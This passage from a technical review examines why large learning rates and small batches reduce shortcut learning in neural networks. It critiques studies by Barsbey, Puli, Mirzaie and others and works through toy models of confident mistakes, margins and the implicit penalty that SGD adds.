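Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on standard image datasets without adding any shortcut. As the learning rate increased, accuracy rose from roughly 60% to 75% on CIFAR-10 and from roughly 30% to 45% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it rose by at most about 1.5 points, to around 64%. On the two CIFAR datasets, the share of attribution on the background and the entropy of the attribution both fell as accuracy rose.

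They argue that these datasets contain hidden or rare shortcuts, and that large learning rates improve ordinary accuracy partly by making networks rely less on these shortcuts. Their attribution maps highlight the outlines of objects more, and backgrounds, colours and textures less, for networks trained at large rates than for those trained at small rates.

These pictures are weaker evidence than they look. Barsbey and colleagues trained ten networks at each of two learning rates and chose test images that were classified correctly by more than 75% of the large-rate networks but fewer than 25% of the small-rate ones. A network that mistakes a bird for a plane has probably relied on something other than the bird, whatever the reason for its mistake. The measures of background share and entropy are better evidence because they give a figure for each learning rate, but they don't establish causation.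 A network that recognises objects better for some other reason would probably also rely less on the background.

Calling these features spurious is also a problem when the training and test data come from the same collection, as they do in CIFAR-10. A background that predicts the class in the training images should predict it about equally well in the test images, so using it should, if anything, raise accuracy.

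A weaker form of the claim still makes sense. Suppose 90% of ships in both sets are at sea. A network that relies on the sea and never learns what a ship looks like will misclassify many of the other 10%. A network that learns both cues will do better on those images without losing much on the rest. Gradient starvation could produce the first kind of network, and a large learning rate might prevent that.

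If this version is right, the gain from a large learning rate should be concentrated on images whose background, colour or texture suggests the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, a gain of 15 points would require such cues to have misled the small-rate network on at least 15% of the test images. That is possible, since even a common cue can mislead, but Barsbey and colleagues don't report how the gain divides between images with helpful and misleading cues. Researchers could also test this version by swapping the backgrounds of test images and checking whether networks trained at large rates lose less accuracy than those trained at small rates.

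Other explanations of the ordinary benefit of large learning rates don't need shortcuts. Smith et al. improved test accuracy at a small learning rate by adding to the loss the penalty that finite steps impose implicitly. You et al. traced a benefit of large initial rates to less memorisation of noise. Either effect could reduce attention to backgrounds as a by-product. The attribution results are consistent with hidden shortcuts, but Barsbey et al. go too far in calling them "strong evidence" that reducing shortcut use contributes to the ordinary benefit.

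The CIFAR networks in the main experiments were also much less accurate than usual. Sadrtdinov and colleagues got about 95% on CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 with standard training techniques, compared with about 75% here. Those techniques may already provide some of the benefit of a large learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues partly address this with a more standard CIFAR-100 experiment, which used AdamW, weight decay, a gradually falling learning rate and a validation set to choose the final network. They report that larger rates still helped.

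### Other optimisers and schedules

The effect on known shortcuts also appears outside SGD with a constant learning rate. On Colored MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern with Adam at rates from about 0.00001 to 0.001. What counts as a large learning rate depends on the optimiser, and these rates aren't comparable with those for SGD because Adam rescales the gradient for each weight.

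PSGD, which rescales the gradient using an estimate of the curvature, produced the widest accuracy range in the study. With PSGD, ResNet-50's accuracy on Colored MNIST varied from 24.2% to 93.1%, compared with 55.7% to 86.4% with SGD. The learning rate rose, stayed constant at a value between 0.000001 and 0.01, and then fell. Some of the low scores may reflect too little training, since a network trained at a rate of 0.000001 is unlikely to move far from its initial weights. The top score shows that a large rate can still work well with a different optimiser and an annealing phase.

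They also tried annealing with ordinary SGD, dividing ResNet-18's learning rate by ten after 1,000 steps on Colored MNIST. Networks that started with a larger rate still did better.

### The first thousand steps

Barsbey and colleagues also tested how long the learning rate has to stay high. They started training ResNet-18 at a rate of 0.1 and lowered the rate to 0.001 after different numbers of steps. When they lowered it after 1,000 steps, the network got nearly all the benefit of training at 0.1 throughout.

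The paper describes this as a CIFAR-10 experiment, but the plot may show a different dataset. Its vertical axis, labelled unbiased test accuracy, runs from 70% to 90%. The paper's ResNet-18 results range from about 60% to 75% on ordinary CIFAR-10 and from 68.3% to 91.5% on Colored MNIST. For either dataset, 1,000 steps with batches of 100 is about two passes through the training data.

This is very early compared with the schedules in work on ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues kept the rate high for 30 or 60 passes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that longer plateaus at a high rate gave better networks. If the benefit against shortcuts is complete after two passes, the slow shrinking of unneeded weights during a long plateau is unlikely to be its main cause. The result fits better with the break-even account, in which the learning rate at the very start limits which solutions a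 network can reach later. It is also compatible with an effect of the network's first confident mistakes on conflicting images, the explanation Barsbey and colleagues favour.

But the experiment doesn't show that the large steps have to come first. Any 1,000 large steps might work, even ones taken after the network has learned the shortcut. To test this, one could train at 0.001 until the network fits the data, raise the rate to 0.1 for 1,000 steps and then lower it again. If the network then stopped relying on the shortcut, that would show that large steps can undo a shortcut as well as prevent one.

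## Confident mistakes that reweight the training data

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of large learning rates to the mistakes a network makes early in training, when it already uses the shortcut but still misclassifies the conflicting images. They argue that a network learns the simple shortcut first at any learning rate, but large steps make its weights and logits grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in the class the shortcut indicates. The loss falls almost to zero on aligned images, where that class is right, but is high on conflicting images, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The few conflicting images therefore supply most of the loss in a batch, much as if the training set contained extra copies of them. Two-stage methods such as the one Nam and colleagues proposed do this kind of reweighting on purpose.

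### How larger logits shift the loss

Proposition 1 in the paper formalises the last step. Take a task with two classes and a network that always picks the class the shortcut points to. Aligned images then have a positive margin, α, and conflicting images have a negative one, −β. Multiplying all the logits by k also multiplies the margins by k, and for large k the losses are

aligned image: ln(1 + e^(−kα)) ≈ e^(−kα)

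conflicting image: ln(1 + e^(kβ)) ≈ kβ

If a batch has C conflicting and A aligned images, the total loss on the conflicting images is about (C/A) · kβ · e^(kα) times the total loss on the aligned ones. Once k is large enough, conflicting images dominate the loss of any batch that contains one, however rare they are.

Suppose a batch has 10 conflicting and 90 aligned images, and the network gives the shortcut's class a logit 1 higher than the other class's on every image. Each aligned image has a loss of 0.313 and each conflicting image a loss of 1.313, so the conflicting images account for 13.1 of the total loss of 41.3, or about 32%. Multiplying the logits by 5 changes the two losses to 0.0067 and 5.007, which raises the conflicting images' share of the total to about 99%.

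The gradient determines the weight updates, though, and an image's gradient with respect to its margin can never exceed 1 in size. The conflicting images' share of the total gradient rises from 23% to 94%. Most of this change comes from the aligned images, whose total gradient falls from 24.2 to 0.6, while the conflicting images' total rises only from 7.3 to 9.9.

### Overshooting the balance point

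The shares don't show which way the weights move. To see that, give a linear classifier one weight for the shortcut and one for the core feature, and let each feature be +1 or −1. Keep the core weight at zero for now, as if the network had not yet begun to learn that feature. The shortcut weight then equals the lead of the shortcut's class. Summed over the 100 images, the pushes on the two weights are:

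| Lead of the shortcut's class | 1 | 2.2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting images' share of the loss | 32% | 71% | 99% |
| Their share of the gradient | 23% | 50% | 94% |
| Net push on the shortcut weight | +16.9 | 0 | −9.3 |
| Net push on the core weight | +31.5 | +18.0 | +10.5 |

Aligned images push the shortcut weight up and conflicting images push it down. These effects cancel when the weight is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, where the classifier gives the shortcut's class a probability of 90%, which is how often the shortcut is right. With small steps, the weight would rise to 2.2 and stop, so the logits would never get large enough for the conflicting images to dominate the gradient. Large steps can overshoot this value. If each step uses the average gradient, a learning rate of 12.5 takes the weight from 0 to 5 in one step, and the next step brings it back to about 3.8.

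The mechanism seems to need finite steps that overshoot, not just fast growth of the logits. If the steps were infinitely small, a larger learning rate would speed up everything equally, including the fitting of the conflicting images, and the network would pass through the same states in the same order. This reliance on overshooting would make the mechanism closely related to the catapult effect, a comparison that Barsbey and colleagues also draw.

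Logits also grow at small learning rates. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers that can fit every training example. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss makes these classifiers' weights grow without limit, because larger weights always lower the loss a little further. But by then the classifier labels the conflicting images correctly, so its growing confidence no longer produces mistakes. Large logits matter here only if they appear before that point.

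The last row of the table is less favourable to the mechanism. As the lead grows from 1 to 5, the push towards the core feature falls by two-thirds, because the aligned images also contribute to that push and their gradients have vanished. This is gradient starvation again. Confident mistakes turn the gradient against the shortcut, but in this example they also slow the learning of the core feature.

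### Evidence from training runs

To test the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at a range of learning rates and recorded the largest share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting images during training. On Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and MNIST-CIFAR, this peak share rose and fell with unbiased accuracy. They call the correlation very strong but give no coefficient. They report similar results for ResNet-18 on Double MNIST and ResNet-50 on Colored MNIST.

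The learning rate could affect both quantities separately. Prunability and class selectivity also rose with the learning rate, so they would also correlate with accuracy in such a sweep. The plotted accuracies on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and MNIST-CIFAR reach about 60%, compared with about 48% in the main sweep, so these runs probably used different settings.

A high share of the loss from conflicting images also doesn't imply overconfidence. In Colored MNIST, 2.5% of the images are conflicting. A network that uses only colour could give the paired digit a probability of 97.5%, exactly how often colour is right, and spread the rest evenly over the other nine digits. The conflicting images would already account for about 86% of its loss. The peak shares in the experiment were between roughly 70% and 90%, so they aren't evidence that the logits overshot.

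A better test would keep the learning rate large but scale down the loss on the conflicting images, so that they make up the same share of the total loss as they would at a small learning rate. If the gain in accuracy disappeared, their larger share of the loss would be a cause of that gain.

Focal loss is close to the reverse experiment because it gives misclassified images more weight without enlarging the logits. In the batch of 100 images above, focal loss with γ = 2 would raise the conflicting images' share of the loss from 32% to 77% at a lead of only 1. When Barsbey and colleagues varied γ, apparently at a small learning rate, the best accuracy on Colored MNIST was almost as high as with a large learning rate. On MNIST-CIFAR, the gain was only about 60% of that from a large learning rate. These results are decent evidence that reweighting helps, but they suggest that large steps do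 something more, at least on MNIST-CIFAR.

Barsbey and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on Colored MNIST at a learning rate of 0.1 and tracked a single neuron's gradient and reliance on colour over about the first 50 steps. The reliance grew until a large update abruptly reduced it, which they call a reset. Such resets would help explain why, in their ResNet-18 trained at a large learning rate, units that favoured colour were much less stable than units that favoured the digit.

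They say mistakes on conflicting images "presumably" drove these large updates, but they did not measure which images the gradient came from. They also saw the resets in a fully connected network, an architecture whose unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST depended only slightly on the learning rate. They measured reliance on colour by attribution, which can't separate a digit from its colour.

*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that full-batch gradient descent doesn't give the same benefit. This is another difficulty for this mechanism, because large full-batch steps should be able to inflate the logits too.

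### A core feature that the network has already learned

Proposition 2 divides the network's output into a sum of a core part, a shortcut part and a remainder. On a conflicting image, the core part favours the true class and the shortcut part favours the wrong one. As the logits grow, the total gradient on the shortcut part becomes larger than that on the core part by a factor of order e^(αk).

On aligned images, both gradients shrink in proportion to k · e^(−αk). On conflicting images, the gradient on the shortcut part grows in proportion to k. The gradient on the core part is zero there because the definition assumes that this part has already converged, meaning that small changes to its weights no longer affect how strongly it favours the true class.

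Assuming that the core part has already converged removes much of the problem, because large gradients can then disrupt the shortcut without disturbing anything useful. But the confident mistakes happen early, when the network may have barely started to learn the core feature. Without the assumption, the conflicting images could produce gradients of order k in the core part too, and the ratio would no longer have to grow exponentially. Those gradients might even help the core part learn.

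A bigger gap is that the remainder can include weights that memorise individual images, and the proposition doesn't limit their gradients. A network could therefore respond to its confident mistakes on the 56 waterbirds on land by memorising those images, without learning to recognise waterbirds in general.

Barsbey and colleagues base the assumption on the stability of the units that favoured the digit at a large learning rate. But a unit can keep favouring the digit while its weights change a lot. Barsbey and colleagues also point out that *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) assumed that the shortcut part was the stable one. They call their own account "far from an end-to-end, convergent explanation".

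### Why the widest margin can favour the shortcut

*Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation based on the solution that training reaches. In its linear task, each input has a core coordinate of +1 or −1 that always equals the label, a shortcut coordinate of +10 or −10, and 298 coordinates of random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples.

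A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples fitted all of them, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 epochs. It got about 90% of the test examples right when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it didn't. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled. The classifier had used the shortcut to fit the training examples where it agreed with the label, and the noise to memorise the conflicting ones.

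Like Nagarajan and colleagues, Puli and colleagues blame the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that keep every margin at 1 or more. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent slowly approaches this classifier's direction. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, but one that uses the shortcut can meet the same requirement with much smaller weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, of which 10 are conflicting, and 10,000 noise coordinates. A shortcut weight of 0.2 gives the aligned examples a margin of 2 and the conflicting ones a margin of −2. The classifier can then add 0.0004 times each conflicting example's noise pattern to its weights, with the sign of that example's label. This raises that example's margin by about 4 and hardly affects the others, because random patterns in so many dimensions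 are nearly perpendicular. All the margins are then well above 1, and the overall size of the weights is about 0.24.

Puli and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this. It assumes that fewer than a tenth of the examples are conflicting, that the noise has enough dimensions compared with the number of conflicting examples, and that the shortcut's scale is large enough. With high probability, the max-margin classifier then depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature and gets at most half of the conflicting test examples right. Nagarajan and colleagues had shown only that such a classifier can give the shortcut some weight. Theorem 1 also holds when there are fewer weights than training examples, so the problem does not require an excess of weights.

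Requiring all the margins to be equal rules out the shortcut in this task. The core feature can give every example a margin of 1, but the shortcut always raises the margins of aligned examples and lowers those of conflicting ones. When there are more examples than coordinates, the noise can't even out these differences, so the only classifier with equal, positive margins is the one that uses the core feature alone (Theorem 2).

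Puli and colleagues therefore designed loss functions that fall as the margin grows to some threshold and rise beyond it. The penalty on squared logits from *Gradient Starvation* works similarly, and they include it among their methods. They tested four such losses with two runs each. Worst-group accuracy was between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA, compared with 72.8% for ordinary training, and between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8%. All the methods, including ordinary training, used group labels on the validation set for tuning and early stopping.

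The success of the squared-logit penalty fits both gradient starvation and the margin account. Puli and colleagues prefer the margin account because a key assumption of gradient starvation theory fails in their linear task, where the penalty still works.

However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) argues that maximising the margin is not the only cause. With a strong penalty on the squared logits, the decision boundary approaches that of a network trained with squared error, which still relies on the shortcut. This counts against the margin account, because squared error is lowest when all the margins are equal. Equal margins may remove the shortcut in the linear task, but networks may not reach them in practice.

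### Do large learning rates equalise the margins?

Puli and colleagues conjecture that a large learning rate combined with strong weight decay makes training too unstable to maximise the margin. This would keep the margins small and similar across examples, much as the loss functions they propose do.

If so, large learning rates help by restraining the logits, whereas Barsbey and colleagues think they help by inflating them. Both could be true if the logits grew quickly at first and then stayed moderate. But a network whose logits stayed small throughout would not make very confident mistakes, so the success of penalties on large logits shows at least that shortcut use can be reduced without such mistakes.

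The evidence for the conjecture comes from CelebA, where Puli and colleagues compared two networks trained with Adam at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001, both with a weight decay of 0.1. The network with the larger rate did about 20 points better on the worst group. At its best epoch, the 13th, its loss was about 0.4 on both the aligned and the conflicting photographs. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 0.67 for the right class, so the network was far from confident. The network with the smaller rate had a higher loss on the conflicting photographs than on the aligned ones.

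The direction of causation is unclear. A network that doesn't use gender to predict hair colour will have similar losses on both groups, whatever made it ignore gender. Puli and colleagues also chose the epoch by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which favours epochs with similar losses on the two groups.

Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite pattern on two other datasets. They divided the average loss on aligned images by the average loss on conflicting images, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal losses:

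| Dataset | Small learning rate | Large learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0039 | 0.0034 |
| Double MNIST | 0.0095 | 0.0000074 |

The difference on Colored MNIST is too small to mean much. On Double MNIST, the large learning rate made the losses more unequal. The average loss on conflicting images was about 105 times the average loss on aligned images at the small rate, and about 135,000 times at the large rate.

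But losses exaggerate differences between margins, because the loss is about e⁻ᵐ when a margin m is large. If each group's margins were large and fairly uniform, the Double MNIST ratios would correspond to gaps of about 4.7 and 11.8 between the groups' margins. Multiplying all the logits by 2.5 would increase the smaller gap to nearly the larger one without changing how much the network relied on the shortcut. The ratios are therefore evidence against the idea that large rates keep margins small, but we can learn little from them about relative margins.

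Barsbey and colleagues' standard runs also don't directly test the conjecture, which involves both a large learning rate and weight decay. Those runs used no weight decay and continued until the network fitted every training image, whereas Puli and colleagues used strong weight decay and stopped early, when the loss was still 0.4.

A large learning rate alone does not stop a linear classifier from maximising the margin. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, studied full-batch gradient descent on linearly separable data. They proved, under mild conditions on the data, that with any constant learning rate the weights keep growing and their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, even if the loss oscillates. The distance from that direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so stopping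 training early could still leave the classifier far from it.

The remaining possible explanations for the CelebA result are weight decay, early stopping, and the differences between deep networks and linear classifiers. The optimiser may also matter, since *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that Adam's tendency to maximise margins depends on the learning-rate schedule.

### Shortcut saturation in small transformers

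A related experiment changes the balance of the training data instead of the learning rate. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers (networks that use attention to combine the items in a sequence) on lists of five whole numbers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a run as a success if the network ever reached 100% accuracy on test lists where the shortcut was always wrong.

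Networks with two layers and two attention heads per layer succeeded in none of the 30 runs when the shortcut was right for 50% of the training lists. Their success rate rose to 43% when the shortcut was right for 70% of the lists, and to 77% when it was right for 90%. The success rate of the smallest networks, with one layer and one head, fell from 33% to 7% and then to zero over the same three levels.

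Chou and Hoang's explanation resembles that of Barsbey and colleagues. When the shortcut is usually right, the network soon fits the aligned examples, and their gradients nearly vanish. The conflicting examples keep producing large gradients, which may eventually reorganise the network around the true rule. In the two-layer, two-head networks trained with a 90% shortcut, the gradient for conflicting examples was on average 16.8 times that for aligned examples at the end of training.

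The ratio was still 8.8 in the smallest networks, which never escaped the shortcut. This is close to 9, the ratio at which the pushes from 90% aligned and 10% conflicting examples cancel, as they did at a lead of 2.2 in the example above. A network can therefore have large gradients from conflicting examples and still rely on the shortcut indefinitely. Chou and Hoang also note that their evidence is correlational.

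The poor results at 50% need a different explanation, because a shortcut that is right half the time does not help a network predict the label. The sum rule was probably too hard for the two-layer networks to learn from scratch. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, all ten runs of the two-layer, two-head network succeeded even at 50%. The shortcut may have helped in the harder version because using it requires learning which numbers are odd, which is part of the sum rule. Learning to recognize a water background does not similarly help a network learn the shape of a bird.

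Chou and Hoang's results are relevant to whether large gradients from examples that conflict with a shortcut can stop a model from relying on it. But because every run used a learning rate of 0.001, the results don't show whether a larger learning rate would produce such gradients.

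## Minibatch noise as a penalty on shortcuts

Catapults and confident mistakes both come from large steps, so in principle they could also help a network trained on the full batch. Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, attribute the benefit to minibatches instead. They argue that SGD behaves as if the loss contained an extra penalty, which grows with larger learning rates and smaller batches and makes networks rely less on shortcuts. They prove this for linear models and report the same effect in deep networks on several benchmarks. They also find that full-batch gradient descent doesn't bring the benefit and may even increase reliance on the shortcut.

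If they are right, a large learning rate is not enough on its own, and raising the batch size along with it may cancel the benefit.

### What finite steps add to the loss

The penalty is a correction for the length of the steps. Take the loss ½x², whose gradient is x, and start at x = 1. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to 0.9. Infinitely small steps over the same stretch of training lead to e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.9048, because the gradient shrinks along the way. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2021 that full-batch descent stays close to the path that infinitely small steps would take on a slightly different loss:

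C(w) + (η/4) · |∇C(w)|²

Here C is the training loss, η is the learning rate and |∇C|² is the squared length of the gradient. In the example, the modified loss is 0.525x², and taking infinitely small steps on it leads to 0.9003, almost exactly the point the finite step reached.

Smith and colleagues worked out the corresponding loss for SGD. The weights move after every batch, so each gradient depends on the batches that came before it. Averaging over all possible orders of the K batches in an epoch gives

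C(w) + (η/4) · (1/K) Σ |∇Cₖ(w)|²

where Cₖ is the loss on batch k. This is the full-batch formula plus one more term, (η/4) · (1/K) Σ |∇Cₖ − ∇C|², which measures how much the batches' gradients differ from their average. In the earlier example of four images with gradients of 1, 1, 1 and −1, the square of the full-batch gradient is 0.25. With one image per batch, the average squared gradient is 1, and the other 0.75 comes from the differences between the batches.

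"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the batch order doesn't have to be random. Smith and colleagues point out that a run follows the same modified loss if it goes through a fixed sequence of batches forwards in one epoch and backwards in the next. The effect depends on the batches differing and on the weights moving between them.

The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small. With 50,000 images, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, this product is 50. Smith and colleagues call their assumption "an extreme approximation", though they add that earlier theories of SGD made even more extreme ones. At practical learning rates, the formula therefore suggests the direction of the effect but not its size. It also doesn't cover rates high enough to make full-batch descent oscillate, so even if the full-batch penalty is harmful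 at small rates, catapults could still help at large ones.

### A penalty on disagreement between groups

To see what the extra term has to do with shortcuts, let g_a be the average gradient of the aligned images and g_c that of the conflicting ones. A batch in which a share rₖ of the images conflict has a gradient of roughly (1 − rₖ)g_a + rₖg_c. Chance variation in that share then adds

(η/4) · Var(rₖ) · |g_a − g_c|²

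to the loss. If conflicting images make up a share r of the training set, the variance for random batches of b images is r(1 − r)/b. With r = 0.05, it is 0.0059 for batches of 8 and 0.00019 for batches of 256. About two-thirds of the batches of 8 contain no conflicting image at all, while a single one makes up 12.5% of its batch. In batches of 256, the share usually stays between 2% and 8%.

When a bird classifier relies on the background, images whose background matches the bird produce small gradients, while images of waterbirds on land produce large ones, so the penalty is high. The penalty would be low if the classifier relied on the bird, because both groups would then have similar gradients. SGD would therefore favour the core feature even without background labels.

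Differences between images in the same group, such as an easy gull and a partly hidden one, also add to the full penalty. In a real network these could easily outweigh the differences between groups, and reducing them doesn't have to involve the shortcut.

### Two classifiers with the same training loss

The four-point model makes the competition between the two penalties easy to compute. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is the pair (y, Bz), where y is the core feature and Bz is the shortcut. z equals y except in a share r of the examples, and B sets the shortcut's strength. The model is named for the four combinations of y and z, as in the toy dataset that Nagarajan and colleagues used. A workshop paper, *On the Potential of the Four-Point Model*, finds that the model can also explain why the core feature is learned faster with small batches.

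A linear classifier with weights w_y and w_z gives aligned examples a margin of w_y + Bw_z and conflicting ones a margin of w_y − Bw_z. With the exponential loss, e^(−margin), the training loss is

C = e^(−w_y) · [(1 − r)e^(−Bw_z) + r·e^(Bw_z)]

and the squared difference between the two groups' gradients is

|g_a − g_c|² = 4e^(−2w_y) · [sinh²(Bw_z) + B²cosh²(Bw_z)]

Sinh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 and cosh x is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, and both grow quickly once x is above 1. The difference therefore rises with reliance on the shortcut and falls as the core weight grows.

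The table compares two classifiers for r = 0.05 and B = 2. One uses the shortcut heavily and the other ignores it, with a core weight chosen to make the training losses equal.

| | Uses the shortcut | Ignores the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core weight, w_y | 1 | 1.83 |
| Shortcut's contribution, Bw_z | 1.47 | 0 |
| Training loss | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Margin on conflicting examples | −0.47 | 1.83 |
| Squared full-batch gradient | 0.026 | 0.109 |
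| Squared difference between groups' gradients | 13.7 | 0.41 |

The full-batch penalty is lower for the classifier that uses the shortcut. At a contribution of 1.47, the aligned and conflicting examples produce equal and opposite gradients on the shortcut weight, so the total gradient is small. However, the difference between the two groups' gradients is 33 times as large for this classifier as for the other one.

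The batch size determines which effect is larger. With batches of 256, the average squared gradient is 0.028 for the classifier that uses the shortcut and 0.109 for the one that ignores it, so the total penalty still favours the shortcut. With batches of 4, the figures are 0.189 and 0.114, so the penalty favours the classifier that ignores the shortcut. The two penalties would be equal at a batch size of about 7.6.

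### A limit on the weights

Comparing two hand-picked classifiers doesn't show where training would end up. In this model, the training loss alone has no finite minimum, because increasing the core weight always lowers it. For any fixed core weight, the loss is lowest when the shortcut contributes ½ ln((1 − r)/r), or 1.47 here.

This makes the four-point model a mild case of shortcut learning. The shortcut's contribution stays near 1.47 while the core weight keeps growing, so even full-batch descent classifies the conflicting examples correctly once the core weight passes 1.47. By then the training loss is 0.1. The learning rate and batch size can therefore only affect how long the classifier gets these examples wrong.

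A finite optimum requires something that limits the weights, such as weight decay or early stopping. A simple choice is to fix their total size. Suppose w_y² + w_z² can be at most 1.34, again with r = 0.05 and B = 2. The next table gives the weights that minimise each modified loss under that limit, using a learning rate of 1 to make the differences visible:

| Training | Shortcut's contribution | Margin on conflicting examples |
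|---|---|---|
| Infinitely small steps | 1.17 | −0.17 |
| Full batch | 1.22 | −0.24 |
| Batches of 256 | 1.22 | −0.24 |
| Batches of 8 | 1.13 | −0.12 |
| Batches of 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Full-batch descent relies on the shortcut slightly more than infinitely small steps would, and SGD with small enough batches relies on it less. Both directions agree with what Mirzaie and colleagues report. The full-batch result follows from the limit on the weights. Weight used for the shortcut is unavailable for the core feature, which holds the shortcut's contribution at 1.17, below the point where the two groups' gradients cancel. A penalty on the remaining gradient raises that contribution towards the cancellation point.

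In this example, batches of 14 or fewer reduce reliance on the shortcut and larger ones increase it. For small learning rates, this threshold doesn't depend on the rate, because the helpful and harmful parts of the penalty both grow in proportion to it. Raising the learning rate therefore amplifies the effect of the larger part, which reduces reliance on the shortcut when batches are small and increases it when they are very large.

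The figure of 14 depends on r, B and the limit, so it shouldn't be applied to photographs. Barsbey and colleagues got large gains with batches of 100. The useful prediction is the reversal itself, since most other explanations of the learning-rate effect give no reason to expect one.

### Images that a network can memorise

The four-point model leaves out memorisation, the option that does the most damage in practice. It has no noise coordinates that a classifier could use to memorise the conflicting examples one by one, as the classifier did in the linear task of Puli and colleagues.

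Once a network has memorised all its conflicting images, the loss on every image is near zero, and so is every batch gradient. The penalty then disappears, however much the network still relies on the shortcut. Smith and colleagues point out that when a model can fit the whole training set, the original and modified losses have the same global minima. A waterbird classifier that memorised its 56 waterbirds on land would be at one of those minima.

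So in a network that can memorise, the penalty has to act before the network fits the training set. It could penalise the route through the shortcut while the conflicting images still have large gradients, leaving the network with core features by the time the penalty fades. This would fit Barsbey and colleagues' finding that 1,000 steps at a large learning rate gave nearly all the benefit. But it makes the theory harder to apply, because comparing minima is no longer enough to predict which one training reaches.

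Vyas and colleagues found that small batches lost their advantage when networks trained on fresh data instead of repeating the same examples. They describe SGD in that setting as taking noisy steps along the "golden path" of noiseless gradient descent. They studied ordinary image and language data without a planted shortcut. If the result also held for data with a planted shortcut, batch size would change how efficiently a network trained but not which cue it used, and the penalty would matter mainly when training repeats the same images.

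### Batch size in deep networks

Mirzaie and colleagues find that the added robustness doesn't lower accuracy in deep networks. *The Silent Helper*, an earlier workshop paper on the same idea, reports that better overall generalisation did not fully explain the gain in worst-group accuracy, and that the networks learned better features.

Better worst-group accuracy may be a by-product of general improvement, since a network that classifies everything better will usually also do better on its worst group. Stable average accuracy would count against that explanation, but some general improvement on hard images might not show up in the average.

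Varying the batch size is also an imprecise test of the theory, because it changes more than the penalty. One epoch of Waterbirds takes 600 updates with batches of 8, 19 with batches of 256 and one with the full batch. If the runs last the same number of epochs, the small-batch network gets far more updates, and if they last the same number of updates, it sees far fewer images. Many image classifiers also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using the average and spread within the current batch. Smaller batches make those estimates noisier, which adds a second source of noise that the penalty doesn't describe.

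The comparison with full-batch descent has a similar problem, because it can separate the effects of minibatch noise from those of oscillation only if the full-batch runs reach the edge of stability.

A sharper test would multiply both the learning rate η and the batch size b by four. The extra term depends on η/b, so it would stay the same, while the steps would become four times as long. If minibatch noise reduces shortcut use, shortcut use should stay roughly constant, as long as the batches are small enough for that term to dominate, whereas it should fall if the reduction comes from catapults or confident mistakes.

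An even more direct test would add the penalty to the loss explicitly, as Smith and colleagues did for ordinary test accuracy, and train at a small learning rate. If this also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, it would show that the penalty is sufficient without long steps or large logits. Splitting the penalty into its full-batch and between-batch parts would then show whether only the second helps, as the linear theory predicts.

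### Training as a game between images

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find the same contrast using a different method in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. In their model, full-batch descent mainly trains the part of the network that detects the shortcut, while SGD mainly trains the part that detects the core feature.

One measure of shortcut use compares pairs of images. In two-class Colored MNIST, some pairs have the same colour but different classes, and others have different colours but the same class. A network that uses only colour gets all of these pairs wrong, because it assigns images to the same class exactly when their colours match. Its shortcut bias is 1, and the bias of a network that uses only the digit is 0.

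In their experiments on this dataset, networks learned colour quickly at the start, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, reduced the shortcut bias. Adding random noise to the pixels increased it, even though the noise contained no information about the class.

Their explanation for the pixel noise concerns the matrix of similarities between training images, whose leading directions largely determine what a network learns first. A feature contributes a direction of strength β to this matrix, and random noise has strength σ. If β is above σ, the squared overlap between the feature's true direction and the one recovered from the noisy matrix approaches 1 − σ²/β². If β is at or below σ, the direction cannot be recovered.

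With invented strengths of 5 for colour and 2 for digit shape, noise of strength 1 leaves overlaps of 0.96 and 0.75. Doubling the noise reduces the overlap for colour only to 0.84, but reduces the overlap for shape to zero. The noise hurts the weaker feature most, which in this dataset is the core feature. The theorem assumes that the noise is independent across entries of the similarity matrix. This is only an approximation for pixel noise, because each noisy image affects a whole row of the matrix.

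The game models training after this early stage. Each training image is a player with two strategies. Its gradient can mainly strengthen either the core subnetwork or the shortcut subnetwork. Its payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update, or zero if it was not in the batch. An image's payoff is highest when the update strengthens the same subnetwork as its own gradient, so a strategy's payoff rises with the number of images that use it.

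The payoffs depend on how far training has strengthened each subnetwork, and on a number γ for how much an image's gradient spills over into the other one. Take γ = 0.2, with the core subnetwork untrained and the shortcut subnetwork trained to a level of 0.1. Li, Gai and Zhang's formula gives these payoffs:

| Image's strategy | Update strengthens the core subnetwork | Update strengthens the shortcut subnetwork |
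|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.02 | −0.20 |
| Shortcut | 0.18 | 0.90 |

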